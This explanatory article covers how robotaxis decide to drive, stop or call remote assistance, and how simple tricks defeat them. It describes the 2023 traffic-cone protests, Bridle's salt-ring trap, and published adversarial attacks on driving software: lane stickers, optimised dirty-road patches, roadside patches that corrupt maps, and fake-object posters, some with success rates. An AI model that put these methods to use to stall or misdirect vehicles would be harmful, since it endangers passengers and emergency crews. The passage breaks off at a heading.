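# Simple tricks and repetitive loops that defeat driverless cars

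## How a robotaxi decides to drive, stop or ask for help

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives with no human at the wheel. A passenger orders it through an app, and sensors and software, together called the driving system, take the car through ordinary traffic to the address. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that its cars were giving over 400,000 rides and covering over four million miles a week in February 2026. Its rivals are much smaller. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reported that Tesla had 42 robotaxis in Texas, compared with 577 for Waymo.

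A robotaxi splits driving into a chain of separate jobs, and trouble in one can halt the car while all the others work perfectly. This helps explain why cars that cope with cyclists, jaywalkers and delivery vans in the middle of San Francisco have been stopped by a traffic cone on the hood, which a human driver with far less practice would get out and move. It also helps explain why one car drove its passenger in circles around a parking lot.

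### From the sensors to the steering

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling along a two-lane street and a delivery van stands double-parked ahead, with a cyclist coming the other way.

A robotaxi first senses its surroundings using cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software turns the raw readings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and labels, such as "van, stationary, hazard lights on" or "cyclist, approaching". The later stages work largely from this list and don't observe the street independently. If an object gets the wrong label, or no label fits it, the error carries through to those stages.

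The prediction system then estimates what each object might do next. The van will probably stay where it is, with a small chance that it pulls out. The cyclist will probably keep going straight.

The route planner chose this street from a map minutes ago, without any information about the van. The behavioural planner now decides whether to go, stop, yield or change lanes. It has to determine whether the van is the tail of a queue, in which case the car should wait, or an obstacle, in which case the car should go round it. Such planners commonly score several candidate manoeuvres, with penalties for delay, crossing the centre line or passing close to the cyclist. The planner can trade these penalties against one another, but it may never break a hard constraint, such as the rule that a path must not run through a space that a person occupies. When every candidate that involves moving breaks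 a hard constraint, the car stands still, however trivial the thing that triggered the constraint.

If the planner chooses to go round the van, a further stage draws the local path, an exact curve with a speed at each point. This stage also keeps some extra distance, called a safety buffer, between the car and the van. Control software converts the curve into steering, throttle and brake commands. The whole process repeats many times a second, so a waiting car can go as soon as the cyclist has passed.

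This is a textbook layout, and any one company's software will differ from it. Newer systems also train a single neural network to do several of these jobs. But the division helps identify where a failure began, and the industry's standard vocabulary uses a similar one. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) separates strategic functions, such as choosing destinations and waypoints, from the tactical work of planning manoeuvres and the operational work of steering and braking. It excludes the strategic functions from what it calls the dynamic driving task. A car can therefore perform that task faultlessly, keeping its lane and yielding to everyone, while following a route that never reaches its destination.

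### What happens when the system is unsure

A robotaxi may be unsure because sensing gives an object two labels with similar probabilities, because prediction spreads probability across too many possible movements, or because planning rates every manoeuvre poorly. The mildest response is to slow down. This often resolves the uncertainty, because it gives the car time to get a better look or the other party time to move off.

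If it does not, the car can ask for remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer its questions or suggest a path, usually without steering it. When the trip cannot or should not continue, the driving system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

The definition of a minimal risk condition covers a car that has pulled onto the shoulder, driven itself back to the depot or simply stopped in its lane. A commentary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this is close to a tautology, because a system will always reach the minimal risk condition if that means whatever stop it can manage. The commentary proposes distinguishing the stop a given system can achieve from the stop that should be expected of it. For example, stopping in the lane may be the best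 a car can do after it hits a deer and loses its sensors. The driving system has still failed, because the road and the wheels would have allowed the car to reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane with a broken driveshaft would not be a failure of the driving system, since no driver could have done better. By that test, a robotaxi that stops in a live lane because its software cannot interpret an object has also failed, even if stopping was its safest remaining option.

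In many awkward stops, the car is still on its trip and waiting for something to change, so it is not formally in a minimal risk condition. The people behind it care whether the stop ends by itself. A stranding is a stop that ends only with outside help. California's regulators count a similar category, the "stoppage event", which is a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance. Waymo has objected to the measure, arguing that nobody can be certain the help was necessary unless an expert reviews each case.

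### What the remote agents can and cannot do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares the company's remote assistance to phoning a friend. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional rendering of what the car has detected, and can rewind both. The agent mostly answers questions sent by the car, such as which lane is closed by an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site. In harder cases, the agent can tell the car to use a particular lane. In the hardest, the agent can propose a path, such as one that uses a private driveway to let a truck out of a blocked street. The car checks the proposed path and can reject it.

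In February 2026, Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, that its agents do not watch over cars and cannot start driving one. According to the letter, they respond when a car sends a request, the exchange usually lasts seconds, and in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the matter before an agent replies. If the connection fails, the car looks for a place to pull over. The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool that lets a specialist prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of the letter, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its operators more control, telling Markey that they may drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

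About 70 Waymo agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, but the ratio doesn't show whether there were enough agents, because it includes cars that were parked or charging. By August the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Whether 70 agents is enough depends on how often cars ask for help and how many ask at once. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars ask.

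The car's ability to reject bad advice is a weaker safeguard than it appears. The same report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent gave it wrong information. A car can check a suggested path against the obstacles it senses, but it has much less to check an answer against when it asked because it could not work out the answer itself. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of the car and its remote assistant should be judged together, which seems right. The car also has to request help itself, so if its software detects no problem, even a better agent cannot help with the driving unless somebody else raises the alarm.

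### Why the car stops, and when stopping is expensive

Stopping is the default because a needless stop wastes a few seconds, while going when the way is not clear may kill someone. If *p* is the probability that going ahead causes a collision, *C* is the harm from a collision and *s* is the harm from a needless stop, then the average harm is *pC* from going and (1 − *p*)*s* from stopping. Stopping is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *s*/(*C* + *s*). If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop (an invented figure, and probably a low one for a serious injury), the car should stop unless it is more than 99.99% sure that the way is clear. A car that follows this rule will quite often stop when it didn't need to, but each of those stops will have been the right choice given the information it had.

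The weak point of the sum is that it treats *s*, the harm caused by a stop, as small and fixed. That harm depends on how long the stop lasts, where the car is standing and who is behind it.

In March 2026 a Waymo car was partway through a U-turn near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, when it stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that a police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly a minute more to switch off the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. The ambulance took another route, and the police reported no serious consequences. The episode lasted less than three minutes, but that is a long delay for someone who is bleeding. Waymo's rule against remote driving also had a drawback here, because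 someone had to get into the car to move it. Waymo defends the rule by saying that remote driving is far more sensitive to lags in the connection.

The Austin case was part of a wider problem. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters.

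A stop also causes more disruption when many cars stop together. On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software also asked remote assistance to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for the reply. Replies normally come promptly. Waymo (2026), in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, reports that at about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The company suspended its service just before 6 pm.

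Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on, so fewer than 64 required someone to fetch the car. Waymo says some of the stops were caused by ordinary congestion rather than dark signals. Asking a person for confirmation is a sensible precaution, and staff can keep up when cars become unsure at different times for unrelated reasons. But the blackout made the cars unsure all at once, so their requests queued up and they had to wait for answers. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask less often.

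The calculation also implicitly assumes that doubtful situations arise by chance. Someone who can create doubt on purpose can make the robotaxi stop whenever they like.

### Deadlock and livelock

In computer science, a deadlock is a standstill in which each member of a group waits for another, and the same thing can happen to vehicles. For example, if four drivers reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each follows the rule of yielding to the car on the right, nobody moves until one of them breaks the rule.

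A livelock is continued movement that makes no progress towards the goal. For example, two people meet in a corridor and both step to the same side of it, then both to the other side, and so on. People get out of this within seconds, usually because one of them stops. Software that always responds to the same situation in the same way can repeat the loop indefinitely unless an engineer has built in a way out. Livelock is harder to detect than deadlock because an alarm for stationary cars will not go off for one that is moving.

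All these failures, both stops and loops, have two possible explanations. They may reflect shallow understanding, meaning that the system behaves competently by relying on surface regularities, without a usable grasp of what is going on. Or each may just be an unhandled input, a situation for which the system has no suitable response, whatever its other abilities.

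## A traffic cone on the hood

The best-known trick against robotaxis started as a protest in San Francisco in the summer of 2023. Two companies, Waymo and the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, were running driverless cars in the city. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns for cycling, walking and public transport, showed that putting a traffic cone on the hood would stop either company's cars. Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why this worked.

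### The Week of Cone

In *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone*, the security writer Schneier (2023) quotes a press report in which a member of the group describes how they discovered the trick by chance. A few of them were out walking one night when they saw a robotaxi with a cone on its hood, apparently disabled. They couldn't tell whether the cone had stopped the car or somebody had put it there to mark a car that had already broken down. They tested it and found that placing a cone on the hood was enough to disable a car.

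They also had a political occasion for using it, because the California Public Utilities Commission was about to decide whether Waymo and Cruise could carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour. The decision had been due by the end of June, but the commission postponed it twice, according to the South China Morning Post's *San Francisco's race for robotaxis cleaves sharp divide over safety*. The new date was 13 July. On 5 July the group announced a "Week of Cone" in an online video, and one copy passed three million views within two days. SFist (2023), a local news site, was sceptical at first because the video's clips were only two or three seconds long.

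A reporter from Mission Local (2023) watched four members of the group use the trick on the night of 8 July. By 10:40 pm the group had stopped one Waymo and two Cruise cars, including two in the middle of Steiner Street. They tried to leave cars with passengers alone, but that night they mistook a car with dark windows for an empty one, and the woman inside swore at them. On their best night that week they stopped about ten cars. Each Cruise car had its own name, so they sometimes recognized one they had stopped before.

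Neither company published figures on how long the cars stood still. Members of the group told Mission Local that a company team could arrive in as little as ten minutes. The television station KPIX filmed a night of coning. SFist (2023) reported from the footage that the cars switched on their hazard lights and stayed put until a technician arrived.

The commission finally voted 3–1 in favour of the companies in August. Cones still stopped the cars that month. *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023), an NPR report carried by KQED, describes two masked people putting a cone on an empty car. Its side lights started to flash, and it was still sitting there after they had cycled away.

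### What the companies and officials said

Waymo replied that the group's understanding of how its cars operate was "incorrect". It called the stunt vandalism and said it would notify the police. Cruise said people who obstructed its cars risked creating congestion. Neither company would confirm or deny that a cone could stop a car. Mission Local's reporter had seen a Waymo car stop, so Waymo may have meant that the group was wrong about the reason. It didn't give the correct reason, and neither company answered when NPR asked why the trick worked.

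The charge of vandalism was doubtful too, because vandalism normally involves damage and a cone causes none. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which permits driverless cars on public roads, knew about the protests and referred questions to the local police, according to KTVU's *Activists disable SF autonomous vehicles by placing traffic cones on hoods*. The police had not told Mission Local whether coning was a crime. The city's transport agency, which had complained for months about robotaxis stopping in the street, now had to say that it did not endorse anything that would make more of them stop.

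The agency had reason to complain. Citing the Washington Post, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 66 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022. Some cars had run over fire hoses and others had blocked fire engines. Taylor also cites Wired's count of 12 incidents that affected the transport agency between September 2022 and March 2023. In August, KQED reported that the police and fire departments had counted 55 cases in six months of robotaxis obstructing rescue operations. These counts overlap and cover different periods, so they shouldn't be added together. The fleets were small, though. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time, and Cruise had 100 by day and 300 at night. The Department of Motor Vehicles made Cruise halve those numbers that August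 after one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

Residents described similar behaviour. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 public comments sent to the commission, including one about "reasonless stops in the middle of the roadway and intersections". A keyword search found 52 sentences about congestion and blocked traffic. This is probably an undercount, because the same search found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes several. Robotaxis were already stopping in the street without a cone, and the cone let people cause such a stop whenever they wanted.

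### Why a cone would stop a car

Safe Street Rebel suspected that the cone hid part of the road from the lidar on the car's roof. Hackaday (2023), a website about hardware and hacking, also described the cone as blocking the sensors and cameras. A small object can hide a large area when it is close to a sensor. If a cone 30 cm wide stands 1.5 m in front of a sensor, it hides a strip of road 0.3 × 30 / 1.5 = 6 m wide at a distance of 30 m, which is more than enough to conceal a pedestrian or an oncoming car. If this explanation is right, the problem began in sensing, and the car stopped because the software detected a gap in its view and the planner could not establish that the way was clear.

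A robotaxi has several cameras and lidars in different places, and a sensor on the roof can see at least partly over a cone. So a blocked view would explain the stop only if the other sensors left a gap that the software could not tolerate. Neither company has said whether there was such a gap.

Alternatively, the car may have detected the cone and treated it as an obstacle in its path. TaxiPoint, a trade publication for taxi drivers, gives this explanation without citing a source. A cone on the hood is already inside the planner's safety buffer, so every possible path starts with a violation. Backing up would not help, because the cone would move with the car. That shared movement is also the clearest sign that an object is resting on the car, so the problem would be hard to detect while the car is stationary. If this explanation is right, the fault lay in planning, because the software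 applied a sensible rule for objects on the road to a cone on the hood.

Mission Local gives a variant of this, without citing a source, in which the cars take cones as signs of an emergency. The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* reports that, according to the group's videos, any fairly large object on the hood would have the same effect. If that is true, the usual meaning of a cone had little to do with why it disabled the cars.

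The stop may also be intentional. In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader signing as Brad Templeton argues that the companies designed these cars to be extremely cautious in their first years and to disable themselves if anything was wrong. By this account, the driving system detects something on the car's body that should not be there, enters a minimal risk condition and stays in it until a person has checked the car. Another reader points out that a car without such a rule might drag large branches or downed wires along the street. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after an accident, and officials suspended the company's licence, according to Fortune (2024). A car that refuses to move while something is touching it will avoid accidents of that kind, though it will sometimes be stuck under a traffic cone.

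The reports seem to fit the intended stop slightly better than the other explanations. If the cone only blocked the view or counted as an obstacle, removing it should have been enough to set the car going again. KPIX's footage, as SFist describes it, shows cars that waited for a technician. But TaxiPoint says the car halts until the cone is gone, and NPR reports that it stays frozen until someone removes the cone. Nobody seems to have recorded what a car did after a passer-by removed the cone. The hazard lights don't show which explanation is right either, since a car might switch them on during any long stop.

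More than one of these explanations may be true. A blocked view or an object inside the safety buffer may have triggered the stop, and a rule that a person must check the car may have prolonged it. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that driving software can be made to behave "as conservatively as possible" because a safety violation would be so serious. This would help explain any of these stops, but Wan had studied open-source driving software, not Waymo's or Cruise's.

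Neither company has published a log from a car with a cone on its hood. A single log would be enough to answer most of these questions, because it would show whether a sensor reported a blocked view, how the software labeled the cone, which rule kept the car from moving, and whether the car requested remote assistance.

### The car has no hands

Stopping for a cone on the hood is reasonable, and a human driver would do it too, because the cone would block part of the view and might slide off into the path of a cyclist. But the driver could then get out, put the cone on the sidewalk and drive away in well under a minute, while an empty robotaxi has to wait for a person to come.

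The driver uses both knowledge and the physical ability to remove the cone, and the two are easy to confuse. The driver recognises the cone, knows that it is light and harmless, guesses that somebody put it there as a joke, and sees that removing it will solve the problem. A robotaxi that knew all this still could not have lifted the cone off. A driver with both legs in plaster who understood all this but could not get out would be stuck too, and no one would conclude that this driver didn't understand traffic cones. The robotaxis' failure to free themselves is therefore very weak evidence about what they recognised.

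A remote assistance agent looking through a car's cameras would recognise a traffic cone at once. It is not known whether the cars in San Francisco contacted an agent, but an agent could not have lifted the cone off the hood, so the companies still had to send a team.

The driver in plaster could lower the window and ask a passer-by to take the cone away, or peer around the cone and creep to the side of the road to let other traffic past. The robotaxis apparently did neither, though neither requires hands. A robotaxi could play a recorded request through a loudspeaker, and it can certainly steer to the kerb, but the two cars on Steiner Street stopped in the middle of the road.

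Whether the cars should have pulled over depends on why they stopped. If the cone hid too much of the road, staying put may have been safest. But if they could see their way to the kerb and stayed where they were because of a rule about safety buffers, they could have stopped somewhere better. Under the test proposed in the Stanford commentary, that would be a failure of the driving system. The cars' inability to remove the cone would explain why they needed help, but not why they blocked the street while they waited.

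The group stopped some cars more than once. A taxi driver who had been stopped this way would be wary the next time masked cyclists approached with traffic cones in their baskets, but nothing in the reports suggests that the Cruise cars behaved any differently the second time. This is probably the best evidence of shallow understanding that the protest provides, but it isn't strong, because even a car that anticipated the cyclists would have had few safe ways to avoid them on a city street.

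Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies transport, told KTVU that driverless cars still meet "one in a million situations that they haven't encountered before". That was a fair description of the first coning but not of those in August, when the companies had known about the trick for more than a month. They may have needed more time to write and test a change. But a cone on the hood is hard to handle even when engineers foresee it, because the car has no way to remove it.

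### Whether the trick still works

Much of the evidence from 2023 concerns Cruise's fleet, which no longer operates. The company never recovered from the accident that October, and Fortune (2025) reports that it suspended operations after failing to relaunch. Waymo has kept changing its cars and software. No reliable source reports a test of a cone on a robotaxi's hood from 2025 or 2026, so it is not known whether the trick still works.

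The closest recent case comes from Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. The company has counted at least 30 attacks there in which somebody threw eggs at its cars, and the police suspect one man with a Toyota Corolla. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) quotes an account of the police report, according to which he stopped in front of the cars and placed orange cones around them to keep them from moving. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* also describes him blocking the cars with both the Toyota and the cones. The cones were on the road rather than on the hood, which is a different problem for the planner, and with the Toyota in the way it isn't clear how much they added.

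Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, writes that the man behind the Denver attacks and earlier protesters paralysed the cars by obstructing their cameras with cones. But the same article says he placed the cones around the cars, so Tangermann has probably confused his method with the one used in San Francisco. The legal question has changed little since 2023. Waymo says the attacks cost it about $2,000 in cleaning, but the district attorney's office declined to bring charges because it saw no damage, though it is still collecting evidence.

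No one can infer the answer from how Waymo's cars treat cones in general, either. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the company recalled the cars in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction zones. A car that stops for a cone in one place may therefore not stop for one in another.

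## Lines painted on the road as a trap

A painted line cannot hold a car, so it works as a trap only if the driving system obeys it. The best-known example is a work of art by James Bridle, who drew two rings of salt on the ground near Mount Parnassus in Greece on 14 March 2017, a solid ring inside a dashed one. In *Autonomous Trap 001*, Bridle (2017) calls it a "performance of a salt circle trap".

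The rings copy a common road marking, a dashed line beside a solid one, which drivers may cross only from the dashed side. A car outside the rings meets the dashed line first, so it may enter. Once inside, it meets the solid line first whichever way it turns, so it cannot legally leave. In Bridle's film, a car drives in and then moves back and forth only slightly.

### The car in the film

"The car in the video is not autonomous," Bridle said in We Make Money Not Art's *Interview with James Bridle about human deskilling and machine understanding*. Hunter-Hart's *This Artist Explains How to "Trap" a Self-Driving Car With Witchcraft*, in the magazine Inverse, also reported this.

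The confusion is understandable, because Bridle was trying to build a self-driving car at the time. Bridle fitted an ordinary car with cameras and sensors, drove it around for days and trained a neural network on the recordings to match speed and steering angle to road conditions. According to Bridle, the software could keep to a lane and react to other vehicles, but only in a very limited way. In VICE's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars*, Bridle calls the car in the picture "a research vehicle" and says, "I don't actually have a self-driving car".

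Later accounts described the artwork as a working trap. Science Gallery London's description of *Autonomous Trap 001* says that Bridle built a self-driving car and that it "cannot leave without breaking its own programming". In July 2022 a Facebook post claimed that the salt ring works on real cars. The post had nearly 100,000 shares when the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced its picture to the artwork.

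The film is therefore not evidence that the trap works. Bridle thought that a machine trained to obey the rules of the road "would and should" obey the rings, but said it was an open question whether real cars' training data included such rules. A network that imitates a driver's steering has no separate rule against crossing solid lines. It avoids crossing them only to the extent that it learned to from its training examples, and hardly any driver has demonstrated what to do inside a closed ring.

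The trap would also catch only cars that read road markings well enough to apply the rule that a line may be crossed from its dashed side but not from its solid side. A car whose software treated a solid line as uncrossable from both sides would stop outside the rings.

### Rules that a planner can break at a price

Suppose that a behavioural planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of waiting and 100 to crossing a solid line, and that it crosses once the total penalty for waiting equals the penalty for crossing. With these invented figures, the car leaves the ring after 100 seconds. If the line is a hard constraint instead, the car stays in the ring even after a day, when the penalty for waiting has reached 86,400.

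Waiting for 100 seconds is a sensible compromise when the planner cannot tell whether the way will clear. If the obstacle is a van that drives off after 40 seconds, the car incurs a penalty of 40, which is less than the 100 for crossing. If nothing changes, it incurs 100 for waiting and another 100 for crossing, so at worst its penalty is twice that of crossing at once. A human driver would leave the salt ring immediately, because the salt will not move and the line has no traffic to separate. The planner in the example gets out without knowing any of this, because its waiting penalties have added up, so a car's escape would not show that it understood the ring.

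Setting a penalty for crossing the line does not guarantee an escape, either. Planners typically plan only some seconds ahead and then replan. If this one plans 10 seconds ahead and restarts its count each time, it compares a penalty of 10 for waiting with 100 for crossing, so it waits every time. To get out, it has to count the time already spent waiting in each new calculation.

Engineers can also rank the rules. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) give each possible path a rank based on the rules it satisfies. With *N* rules in order of importance, the rank is 2^*N* minus the sum of 2^(*N* − *i*) over every rule *i* that the path satisfies, and the car takes the path with the lowest rank. Suppose the rules are to avoid collisions, then not to cross solid lines, then to make progress. Staying in the ring satisfies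 the first two, for a rank of 8 − (4 + 2) = 2. Leaving satisfies the first and third, for a rank of 8 − (4 + 1) = 3, so the car stays, however long it has been there. If a truck were about to hit it, staying would satisfy only the second rule, for a rank of 6, and the car would cross the line, whereas a hard constraint against crossing would keep it in the ring.

The priority given to each driving rule can determine how a car passes a stationary vehicle, as *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) showed with planning software for a research car. When staying in the lane took priority, the planned path stayed entirely within the lane but passed closer to the other vehicle than the clearance rule allowed.

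Planners can also score how badly a path breaks a rule. In an example from *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that reaches 1 m into the next lane gets a violation score of 1 m. Edging over a line to pass a van therefore gets a low score, but this scoring would not help much in the ring, where the whole car has to cross the line.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys methods that treat traffic rules as strict constraints and methods that treat them as penalties. One planner it describes removes illegal manoeuvres before choosing among the rest. When it detects a no-passing zone, for example, it rules out changing lanes to overtake. If a planner of this type treated the solid ring the same way, it would have no manoeuvre available for leaving the ring.

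### What Waymo's cars do at a solid line

Waymo's cars can now cross a solid line when they have a reason to. Chris Ludwick, a product director at the company, told the Wall Street Journal that the rule against crossing a double yellow line can conflict with the rule against obstructing traffic. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the cars now cross the double line to go around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. One passenger told Bindley that her Waymo had once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

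In a radio interview carried by KRWG (2025), Bindley added that Waymo denied intending to make its cars bend the rules, though it had deliberately made them "more confidently assertive". The two statements are hard to reconcile if crossing a double line counts as bending a rule. Waymo presumably means that the car chooses between two rules when it cannot keep both. It has not published the penalty its planner assigns to crossing a solid line, or said whether that penalty falls as the car waits.

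The change may not have solved the problem. In November 2026 a Tesla driver filmed 23 Waymo cars behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. In *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, the blogger Herger (2026) infers from the video that the van had apparently parked in the second lane and that the double solid line kept the cars from passing it. This reading conflicts with Ludwick's account unless something else, such as oncoming traffic, made crossing too risky. It's also possible that only the first car was waiting because of the line and the others treated the cars ahead as an ordinary queue.

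A driverless car that crosses painted lines too readily can also be dangerous. A driver in Inglewood, California, filmed a Waymo car on the wrong side of a double yellow line, facing oncoming traffic, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026). The car then cut in front of the driver to get back into the correct lane. ABC7 gives no reason for the manoeuvre, so the car may have mistaken its lane rather than decided to cross the line.

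### Maps, lidar and remote assistance

Many driving systems compare what they sense with a high-definition map, which records road edges and lane lines to within centimetres. Such a map would not show the salt rings that Bridle poured. If the software gave the map priority over the cameras, the car would drive out over the rings.

Road crews change markings and close lanes, and a car that always relied on its map would miss the changes. In November 2026 Waymo recalled over 4,400 cars after several had entered closed freeway lanes. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company changed its software on 6 November, and that a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Wilkins doesn't attribute the errors to the map, but relying too much on a map could cause the same error.

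Lidar would help less with the rings than with other visual tricks. In a 2025 video, the YouTuber Mark Rober set up a wall painted to look like a road. A Tesla that relied on cameras hit it at 40 mph, while a Lexus with lidar stopped in time, according to 98.7 The River's *Self-Driving Tesla Crashes Into Wall Painted to Look Like a Road* (2025). Lidar could help there because it detects solid objects ahead. In the salt ring, it would confirm that the ground is flat enough to drive over, which would help if the software had mistaken the salt for a kerb, but it cannot detect whether a line is legally binding.

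A remote assistance agent would see at once that the rings were not a real road marking and could suggest a path across them. But if the car checks suggested paths against the same hard constraint, it will reject this one unless the company lets agents waive the rule. The car might not need an agent, since Waymo (2023) wrote that its cars already resolved the vast majority of their stops without assistance.

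With all this in place, a salt ring would probably not hold a Waymo car for long, though nobody seems to have tried it.

### Stickers and dirty patches

A car caught in Bridle's ring would have detected the lines correctly but followed them too strictly. The best-known experiments with markings concern a different fault, in which the software detects a lane that isn't there. Better lane detection would protect a car against false lanes, but it wouldn't help a car in the ring, because the fault there is in planning.

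*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes two kinds of attack on the lane detection in Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human has to supervise. The researchers first tried to make the car miss a real lane line. Patches around the line removed it from the car's display, but they were conspicuous enough that a driver would probably have noticed them. The researchers concluded that the software was robust against this attack, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines.

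Tencent Keen Security Lab then tested whether software so good at recognising damaged lines would also accept marks that were not lines. The software accepted a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection as lane markings, and the car steered itself towards the oncoming lane. The lab attributed this to the car's reliance on cameras alone to detect lanes. The software had no check to reject a lane leading into oncoming traffic. The test was a demonstration, and the lab gave no success rate.

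Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. That defence doesn't apply to a driverless robotaxi. But the test used software from 2018, so it is weak evidence about Tesla's robotaxis today.

The following year, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen et al., 2020; presented at USENIX Security in 2021) tested whether a driver could react in time. The study targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on roads with proper lane lines, which Tencent's test had not used. The attack was a road patch with a grey pattern that looked like dirt but distorted the lane that the software detected.

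Fooling the system for one camera frame moves a car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph, because the system limits how fast the steering can turn. The car has to drift 735 mm to leave a highway lane, so the pattern has to keep working from frame to frame, even as the car's swerve changes the camera's view of it. The researchers used a model of the car's motion to predict those views and optimised the pattern for all of them together.

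Across 80 scenarios built from recordings of real driving, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time and took less than 0.903 seconds on average. An average driver needs about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard, so Tesla's answer would not have applied here. In simulation, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck every time. In a real car, it hit dummy obstacles in all 10 trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. For those trials, though, the researchers fed recorded effects of the attack into the car's software instead of putting a patch on the road. They also assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system, which is easier to get for open-source software than for the software in a robotaxi.

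### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Lou, Xu and colleagues examined software that maps the road from the car's cameras as it drives, which is cheaper than surveying every road in advance. They found that the software tends to draw both sides of a road alike. In 100 scenes where only one side of the road diverged, as at a fork, one model drew 60 as symmetrical without any interference.

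A light or a printed patch at the roadside made the bias worse. In tests on recorded driving data, up to 44% of the targeted routes became unreachable because the map showed a continuous road edge where there was a turning. In other cases the map put a turning too early, and as many as 27% of the planned paths ran into the real edge of the road. The researchers also produced the mapping error at five real locations with their own test car. Like the salt ring, the false road edge keeps the car from taking an exit that is physically open, but here the software has misread the road.

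*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested posters that look like road surface and make camera software detect objects that do not exist. Against one detector, they succeeded 62.6% of the time under the loosest standard, which required the false object to appear within 2 m of the intended spot, and 23.3% under the strictest, which required 0.5 m. The posters depended on accurate colour, and the researchers expected them to work poorly in rain or at night but did not test this.

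An attack can also fool one component without changing how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not change the behavior of the complete driving system. Results for a single detector or mapping model may therefore overstate the danger to a robotaxi, which also tracks objects over time and often has lidar.

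None of these studies tested a commercial robotaxi, and there seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that used stickers, patches or salt against one. Even research on driver assistance often doesn't include road tests. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), for example, inserted the errors that a patch would cause directly into the software's output. The available evidence on how robotaxis in service handle road markings comes from Waymo's statements and from videos like the one on Brannan Street, and it mostly concerns real lines that the cars obeyed or crossed.

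## Harmless objects that make the planner stop for good

Waymo's driving code is private, but Autoware and Baidu's Apollo are complete driving systems with public code. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched that code for needless stops and found that two cardboard boxes beside an empty lane could stop a car for good, even when the software had the exact position of both boxes.

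### An empty lane that counts as blocked

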